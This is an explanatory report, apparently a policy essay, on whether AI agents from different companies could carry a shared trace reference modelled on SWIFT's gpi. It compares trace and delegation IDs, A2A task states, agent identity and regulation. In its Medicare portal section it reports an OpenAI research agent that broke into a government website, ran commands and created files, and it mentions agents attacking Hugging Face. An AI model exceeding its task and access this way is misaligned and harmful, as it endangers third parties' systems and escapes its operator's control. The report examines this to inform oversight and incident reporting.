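All seven entries have the same trace identifier. The marketplace is the sender for both courier jobs, so the company names don't show which load failed. But the parent identifier links step 7 to step 3, so the buyer is missing eight chairs, not 12.

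One task can have several parent requests. The courier may collect goods for five customers in one trip, and the buyer may pay for a month of orders with one transfer. Dang and colleagues describe the same problem in programs that process requests in batches, and warn that copying the incoming trace information everywhere can result in a false parent. The courier would need to keep a list of the orders on each trip, and the buyer a list of the orders paid under each UETR.

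### Who authorised which step?

Even a complete tree records only what led to what. Suppose the buyer's office manager allows the agent to spend 2,400 euros on chairs, and a colleague separately allows it to spend 1,000 euros on lamps. The agent combines both in one request to save on delivery, and the marketplace's agent adds insurance for 150 euros. The trace shows which request led to the insurance but not which person's budget it belongs to.

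Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* that this is a general problem. They use "delegation" to mean the lasting permission that a person or service gives an agent. If the records contain no information about delegations, at least two ways of matching actions to delegations will fit them, so nobody can tell afterwards which is correct.

The paper's illustration contains an error. It sorts six actions once by trace and once by tool and presents the results as two different assignments, but both methods give the same answer because the three actions in one trace are also the only three that use Google's Drive. The proof does not depend on this illustration. In the chair order, assigning the insurance to either budget leaves every log entry unchanged.

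The proposed remedy is a gateway that intercepts an agent's calls to tools and writes a delegation ID into the record as each call is made. A session or task ID would not be enough, because one delegation can produce several sessions when an agent retries, and a flat ID can't show that a helper agent got its permission from another agent. Putting the delegation ID in a header would not settle who may create one, and a missing ID could mean either that there was no delegation or that the record was lost. *The Agent Operating System* takes the same view of the structure and records a trace ID and a delegation ID, each with its own parent.

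SWIFT did not need this second tree because each UETR belongs to one payment, ordered by one customer. Payment chains can also have trouble with authority, as the Bangladesh Bank theft showed, but the question there was whether the order was genuine, not which of several permissions covered it. Signed payment mandates, which belong to separate protocols used alongside A2A, can prove that a buyer approved a payment but not how far the order has progressed.

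### What does "completed" mean?

A2A version 1.0 has nine task states. Four are final: completed, failed, cancelled and rejected. Some of the others resemble the Tracker's codes.

| Payment status | Nearest A2A state | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Credited (ACCC) | Completed | The agent decides what counts as complete |
| Rejected (RJCT) | Rejected or failed | A2A separates a refusal from an error |
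| Waiting for documents (ACSP/G003) | Input required | A2A's state covers any missing information |
| Delayed (ACSP/G002) | Working | A2A does not distinguish slow work from normal work |
| Passed on (ACSP/G000) | None | The caller can't see that another agent has the job |

When bank B needed the supplier's address, the Tracker had no status code for that, but an A2A agent could report that it needed input. A2A has a larger gap, though, because it has no status for "passed on". While the furniture makers and the courier do their work, the buyer sees only that the marketplace's agent is working. Ghumare explains that the protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller sees the states of its own task but not the agent's tools or plans.

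The important difference is that agents may not agree on what "completed" means. When bank C reports a credit, every bank takes it to mean that the money is in the customer's account. In the chair order, the furniture maker's agent may mark its task complete when the chairs are packed, the courier's when it has booked a van, and the marketplace's when both of the others have finished. All three could report success while the buyer has no chairs. A2A specifies the name of the state but not its meaning. According to Ghumare, it also has agents describe their skills with names, tags and examples rather than a formal definition.

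The sample audit record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) would not fix this, because its outcome field allows only completed, failed or rejected. The record is otherwise well designed for joining logs, with one ID for the whole workflow, another for the parent task, and the identities of both agents.

An agent may also be wrong about what it did. *ExecWeave* (2026) points out that a span can record what a program declared instead of what actually happened, so the span isn't independent proof. If a coding agent records that it deleted a file, checking the operating system gives better evidence. The proposed system therefore combines the application's own trace with separate observation of what ran. This works on a computer that the observer controls. If an agent orders office chairs, the buyer can check whether they are in the office.

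The Tracker has the same weakness, but a bank's report refers to a single entry in a ledger, which an auditor could check later. Companies in one trade could agree on something similar, such as counting a delivery as complete only when the recipient has signed for it. That would probably work for chairs, parcels and hotel bookings, but it would not work for a task like "find us a reliable supplier", where two reasonable people might disagree about whether the agent had finished.

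### Who is at the other end?

If bank C reports a false credit, the other banks know which bank did it and, in almost every case, which country's authorities supervise it.

An A2A agent is described by an "agent card", a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's skills and how to reach it. Since version 1.0, the protocol has had exact rules for signing the card. Ghumare stresses that a signature protects the card from tampering but does not show that its owner is trustworthy. A2A has no standard registry for looking up the owner. A fraudster can copy a known courier's card and change only the address where jobs are sent.

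Trace identifiers are even easier to misuse because anyone who sends a web request can write one. W3C warns that an attacker could reuse identifiers to mix up different traces. A shared reference would therefore help the four companies only if they also knew who had written each entry. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists among the open problems who may vouch for an agent and how a company should judge a claim from an organisation it has never dealt with. Agents can also create helper agents during a job, so a list of approved agents might be out of date within minutes.

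*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) suggests attaching evidence to each action. Its "trust-evidence envelope" would link one delegated action to a named party, the task, the company relying on the evidence, and the organizational boundary the action crosses. The courier could then check the evidence for this collection without having to decide whether the marketplace's agent is trustworthy in general. This is sensible for high-value jobs, though it requires much more work from each company than copying a 36-character identifier.

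### Which parts carry over?

| Part of gpi | For agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A random reference that anyone can create | Works as it is | W3C's trace identifier already does this |
| Access only for parties to the transaction | Works between two agents | A2A already tells agents to check who is asking, and a task ID alone should not grant access |
| Copying the reference unchanged | Needs change | Work that branches also needs parent and delegation identifiers |
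| One central record | Needs change | The companies have no common operator, so separate logs have to fit together |
| A short list of statuses | Needs change | Each trade has to define completion for itself |
| Refusing messages without a reference | Fails on the open web | No network checks every message |
| Confirmation by a known, supervised party | Fails in general | An agent's owner may be unknown and subject to no supervisor |

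Blocking a payment in transit, as Stop and Recall does, fails for the same reason as refusing messages.

These verdicts apply to agents that meet on the open web. A marketplace that carries all the messages between its registered sellers and couriers is more like SWIFT. It could refuse a job without a reference, define "delivered" for everyone and remove a courier that reports falsely. It would also see every company's business, and unlike SWIFT it would not belong to the companies that use it. If the courier subcontracted a delivery to an agent outside the marketplace, the record would have the same gap as a payment with an off-network leg.

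## Who could require AI agents to carry a shared reference?

SWIFT made every bank on its network carry the UETR within two years of launching gpi. No organisation has comparable power over AI agents that deal with one another on the open web. Card networks, protocol projects, the companies that run AI models, regulators and SWIFT itself each have some. By late 2026 several of them had published principles or rules that relate to agents' records, but none required the companies involved in an order like the one for 20 chairs to share a reference.

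### What gave SWIFT its power

Four conditions made the mandate possible:

1. The banks' payment messages passed through one network, and that network could refuse them.
2. The banks that had to obey the rule owned the network.
3. Every user was an institution that SWIFT and the other banks could identify.
4. Every bank spent money on inquiries, so each stood to gain something from tracking.

The UETR spread quickly because SWIFT could refuse messages without one. Confirmations depended on the third condition, because a red status puts pressure on a bank only if the others know which bank it is. SWIFT's ownership made the rules easier for banks to accept, since it was not a competitor and they had some say through their national groups.

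The fourth condition was the weakest. Bank C gains little from confirming the supplier's payment, but it also has customers who send money abroad, and it needs other banks to confirm those payments. Companies in an ordinary trade seldom swap roles this way. The courier delivers for the marketplace every day and may never order anything through it, so it would do the reporting while others benefited.

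| Candidate | Can it refuse messages? | Do its users own it? | Does it know who they are? | Do its users share the cost of inquiries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card network | Yes, for card payments | No | Banks and shops, yes; agents, only in part | Banks and shops do, through disputed payments |
| Protocol project | No | There is no network to own | No | Each company pays for its own |
| Model or cloud provider | Yes, on its own service | No | Yes, its own customers | Mostly the customer whose agent failed |
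| Large marketplace | Yes, on its own platform | No | Yes, its sellers | Sellers and the marketplace do, through complaints |
| Regulator | No, but it can fine companies | No | Companies in its territory | Depends on the trade |
| SWIFT | Yes, for bank payments | Yes | Yes | Yes, for payments |

### Card networks and the six banks

Card networks are best placed to require a shared reference for purchases that consumers make by card. A network carries the approval request from the shop's bank to the customer's bank, so it could insist that the request include a reference to the agent's order. Adding one field should not be a technical problem. Visa already analyses 500 data elements in each of its more than 200 billion transactions a year, according to its *Security and Trust*.

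The networks have concentrated instead on whether an agent has permission to buy. Visa's agent programme is meant to help shops tell authorised agents from malicious bots. Google and Mastercard have announced a cryptographic framework called Verifiable Intent, according to Trusted Agents' newsletter *The Agentic Shift*. Sellers have had less scrutiny. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, reported that a scam-detection service had found fake versions of established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations.

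An opinion piece in American Banker compares this with the early years of online shopping, when the industry learned to accept card payments faster than it learned to check who was paying, and spent years containing the fraud. If the comparison is right, the networks will work on identity for a while before they turn to tracking.

A card network also sees only the payment, so it would not know whether the courier had collected the chairs. In the example it would not see the payment either, because the buyer paid by bank transfer. Shops that disliked a new rule would have little say, since they don't own the network. Payments Industry Intelligence (2026) reported that some European payment schemes are building their own alternative to Visa and Mastercard, so a rule by one network might not cover all consumer payments.

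Banks have asked for something closer to tracking. On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, a set of principles for purchases that AI agents make or help make. The principles cover transparency, safety, privacy and data, choice, and interoperability. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), the banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after the payment.

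The banks' reason is familiar from the history of gpi. When a purchase goes wrong, they write, disputes "do not involve all relevant parties across the value chain" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side*, 2026). The agent's provider knows what the customer asked for, the bank knows about the payment, and the shop knows what it sent. To record a purchase from instruction to outcome, therefore, either one company must collect everything or all three must keep a shared reference.

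A shared reference would suit the banks' other demands better. According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), a Greek news report, the banks want each company to see only the data it needs and to ask for consent before using or passing on more. But neither PYMNTS nor InfoCom describes a common identifier in the banks' proposal. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable. They define agentic commerce as payments between a consumer and a merchant, which would leave out the furniture maker and the courier.

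The six banks invited others to join them and promised a further paper on putting the principles into practice, according to The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*. They may be late. Pizzolato (2026) pointed out in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies were already building the technology. The banks have some commercial leverage, because only 24 per cent of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay, according to PYMNTS's research. A network that could show customers what their agent had done might persuade some of the others.

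### Protocol projects, model providers and platforms

The projects that maintain A2A and the Model Context Protocol can write a rule that every message must include a reference, but they cannot enforce it because the messages don't pass through their systems. If the marketplace drops the buyer's reference, the courier's software still receives a valid job and has no reason to reject it.

These projects do control the default behaviour of their software. A toolkit that passes trace fields on by default, as the newer Python package for the Model Context Protocol does, does much the same job as the connecting software that added missing UETRs. Defaults affect only the companies that use the toolkit, and a company that wants to hide its suppliers can change the setting. Still, this is probably the easiest step for anyone on the list, and it doesn't require a vote.

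A model provider knows its customers and can cut them off, which makes it more like SWIFT. But it sees only its own side of an order. The buyer's agent might run on one company's model and the courier's on a competitor's, and each provider would log its half of the conversation under its own reference numbers. The providers have no jointly owned body that could match the two logs.

Platforms can turn agents away, but a refusal by one platform, even a very large one, does not settle the terms for the rest of the market. In September 2026 Amazon announced that it was blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, according to *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* (2026), a Russian news report. That same week, Payments Industry Intelligence reported that PayPal had agreed to let Muse users check out across its merchant network. By contrast,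 a bank whose message SWIFT rejected had no comparable network to try.

### SWIFT

SWIFT meets all four conditions, but only for payments. Its network connects more than 11,500 institutions, but few of the companies that might use agents are among them.

In March 2026, Swift announced the roll-out of its retail payment scheme, promising end-to-end traceability without mentioning AI agents. By then it had also published a first edition of the scheme's rulebook (Swift, 2026). An AI agent that pays a foreign supplier through a member bank would get the same tracking as a person.

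The shared ledger is a separate project for corporate and treasury payments. A bank records a commitment to pay on it, and the ledger checks that the money is available before the payment goes ahead. The banks use tokenised deposits, ordinary bank deposits in the form of digital tokens, so they can pay one another at night and at weekends. SWIFT runs the ledger, the banks keep control of their assets, and final settlement still happens in existing systems.

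Seventeen banks were preparing to test Swift's blockchain ledger with live payments. According to a press release reproduced in Glenbrook's *Swift’s Blockchain Ledger Ready for Use*, the ledger "could support" agentic commerce in future. It runs around the clock, as agents do, which makes it somewhat useful to them, but it records payment commitments, not orders or deliveries.

AI was the theme of Sibos, SWIFT's annual conference, held in Miami from 28 September to 1 October 2026. *Sibos Wrap-Up Examines AI Agents’ Role in Financial Market Services* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a panel with J.P. Morgan, the blockchain company Chainlink, and GLEIF, the foundation behind a standard code for identifying companies. The speakers discussed how agents that take part in markets could affect the safekeeping and administration of securities. That work is very different from ordering chairs, but a code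 that identifies the company behind an agent would help with the problem of unknown owners. *When the buyer is an algorithm*, a paper for the conference by the consultancy Thoughtworks, lists five competing specifications and describes agent identity as unresolved.

SWIFT could link payments to orders by requiring each payment message to include the reference of the order it pays for. The network could check that the field was filled in, but not that the reference was correct. Banks would also depend on the paying company to supply the reference, and the same dependence on customers has just delayed structured addresses. An optional field would avoid this problem but add little, because a buyer can already link the two by storing the UETR with its order.

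### Regulators and logs

A regulator can impose duties on companies that share no network, although it can't stop a message. Under the European Union's AI Act, Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use them to keep the logs for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported.

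"High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, so an agent that orders office chairs would probably fall outside the rules. Even if the rules covered all four companies in the example, each would keep a log under its own numbers. The Act does not require log entries to include an identifier that another company would recognise, so a complete set of four logs would leave the buyer no better off than it was on Friday.

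On paper, a law could close the gap by requiring any company that receives a request with a reference to keep the reference in its log and pass it on with any work it delegates. That would copy the most important sentence of SWIFT's 2018 rules without setting up a network. But enforcement would be much weaker, because inspectors would find a missing reference months later, if at all, and the courier might be in a country with no such law.

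Some regulators have begun to discuss what companies should share. GFTN published a programme for a roundtable in Singapore on 16 November 2026 that listed a Bank of England official and included the question of what each party in agentic commerce would have to "adopt, require, or share", and by when.

The measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Reference shared across companies? | Position in late 2026 |
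|---|---|---|
| Six banks' principles | None described; they ask for an auditable record | Voluntary, no timetable |
| SWIFT's retail scheme | Yes, among banks | In use; banks choose whether to join |
| SWIFT's shared ledger | Among participating banks, for payment commitments | Pilot |
| Model Context Protocol's trace rule | Yes, where companies use it | Final, but nobody enforces it |
| EU AI Act | No; each company keeps its own log | High-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
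| Australia's incident reporting | No; companies would report to the government | Planned |

### The Medicare portal

Australia's plans follow an incident in which two organisations each knew part of what happened. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system.

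The agent had found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public page, without a password. It listed files, read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor.

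The break-in happened on 18 June in America, which was 19 June in Australia. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days from the American date, or 83 from the Australian one. The table uses Australian dates.

| Stage | Dates | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's record of the incident | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Neither side had noticed |
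| OpenAI's record to its email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI wanted to complete its investigation |
| Email to the prime minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 | A daily inbox check, a weekend, technical checks and internal briefings |

A shared reference would have helped little in the first stage. If every request from the agent had included an identifier that led back to OpenAI, the portal would have stored it among thousands of others, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, was looking for a break-in. The Tracker would have had the same problem with the false orders from Bangladesh Bank. OpenAI, which operated the agent, was better placed to notice because it knew that a research task should not involve creating files on somebody else's server. But it found the incident only when it went back through "billions" of runs after its agents had attacked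 the company Hugging Face in July.

A duty to report would have helped most in the second stage. If the law had required a first notice within three days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to send one by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The delay mattered because anyone who found the weakness in the portal could have used it. Services Australia took the site offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had the incident on file.

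Bot Mutiny explains that OpenAI told the agencies late because it wanted to give them a detailed account. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The gpi rules have worked this way from the start, since a bank gets full marks for reporting a delay before it knows the outcome.

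In the third stage, the problem was where the message went. OpenAI wrote at 2:42 a.m. to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's security staff saw it almost 36 hours later in their daily sweep. Bangladesh Bank's stop requests had also reached RCBC in a form that staff did not treat as urgent. A legal deadline would achieve little unless governments had a direct channel like the one in Stop and Recall, with somebody on duty.

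A shared reference would have been useful here too. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the weakness, and on 18 September it was still going through its logs to check that the agent had done only what OpenAI described. With a common identifier, staff could have found the agent's labelled requests in one search. They would still have had to look for unlabelled ones, because an agent that can run its own commands might send requests that bypass its operator's software.

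On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government also plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and intends to put a bill to parliament in 2027.

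AI companies may not resist such a requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report incidents their agents cause, and admitted that reporting is currently at their own discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI has also promised a task force with independent Australian experts to work on notification, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. Neither the duty nor the task force involves a reference that both the developer and the affected website would hold.

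### Objections to a central tracker

A record of agents' orders would allow more surveillance than a record of payments. The Tracker shows that a firm paid a supplier, while an order trace could show what a person bought, which alternatives the agent considered and who delivered it. The US Treasury went to SWIFT for data because SWIFT held so much of it in one place, and authorities would have the same reason to go to a central agent tracker.

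One answer is for a central directory to hold only the reference and the names of the companies that have records under it. If the chairs don't arrive, the buyer sends a question with the reference, and the directory forwards it to the marketplace, the furniture maker and the courier. Each company checks that the buyer is a party to the order and answers from its own log. The buyer needn't learn the courier's name, which would protect the marketplace from customers who want to bypass it. The directory's operator would still know who trades with whom, and for some goods that alone is sensitive.

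The companies could also pass the question from agent to agent without a directory, as banks did with inquiries before gpi. Software could do this in seconds, where people took days. The method fails if one company in the middle doesn't reply. That company may be the one at fault, so a design with no central party works worst in the disputes where the buyer most needs an answer.

A central service is a single point of failure. If it works 99.9 per cent of the time, it is down for about nine hours a year, and for everybody at once. Separate logs avoid this but have small failures more often. If six companies can each answer 99 per cent of queries, roughly one query in 17 comes back incomplete. Separate logs still seem better for tracing a late delivery, because the buyer can ask again an hour later. They also limit theft, since somebody who breaks into the courier's system gets only the courier's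 records.

In either design, orders can continue during a failure as long as the reference travels with the messages and no company has to ask permission before acting. A service that could block an order in progress would lose this advantage.

**Market power.** Whoever runs the tracker could charge too much, favour its own agents or study its customers' business. InfoCom reports that the six banks' paper lists similar risks for agent payments, including compulsory digital wallets, limits on agents' access to platforms and higher charges for rival providers. SWIFT's answer was user ownership, which gives banks a way to object to a price or a new product. Couriers, furniture makers and software companies have no common body that could own a tracker, and would have to create one before seeing any benefit. Open standards with several competing directories would be easier to start, though each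 directory would hold only part of the market.

**Burden on small firms.** Copying a reference takes a company almost no effort once its software does it, but reporting outcomes takes work. A courier who made 60 deliveries a day and spent 20 seconds entering each one would lose 20 minutes a day. Many couriers already scan parcels on delivery, so that scan could serve as the report. A small furniture workshop has no scanner, so somebody would have to provide such companies with a free screen for entering outcomes, as SWIFT did with the Basic Tracker. SWIFT could pay for that from its large paid business, but a regulator or an open-source project would have to find the money elsewhere.

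The agents that cause the most trouble are the least likely to carry a genuine reference. A fraudster can leave it out, invent one or copy somebody else's. Websites could refuse visitors without a valid reference, but the Medicare page served researchers and the public, who have none. A rule strict enough to keep out the agent would have kept them out too.

Some banks were outside gpi too, but it was already useful to its members when it covered about a tenth of SWIFT's cross-border payments. Similarly, a courier and a marketplace could use a shared reference to trace their joint orders before everyone else adopted it. Partial adoption would help with missing parcels and disputed invoices, but it is a poor defence against break-ins, because a website has to protect itself against every visitor, with or without a reference.
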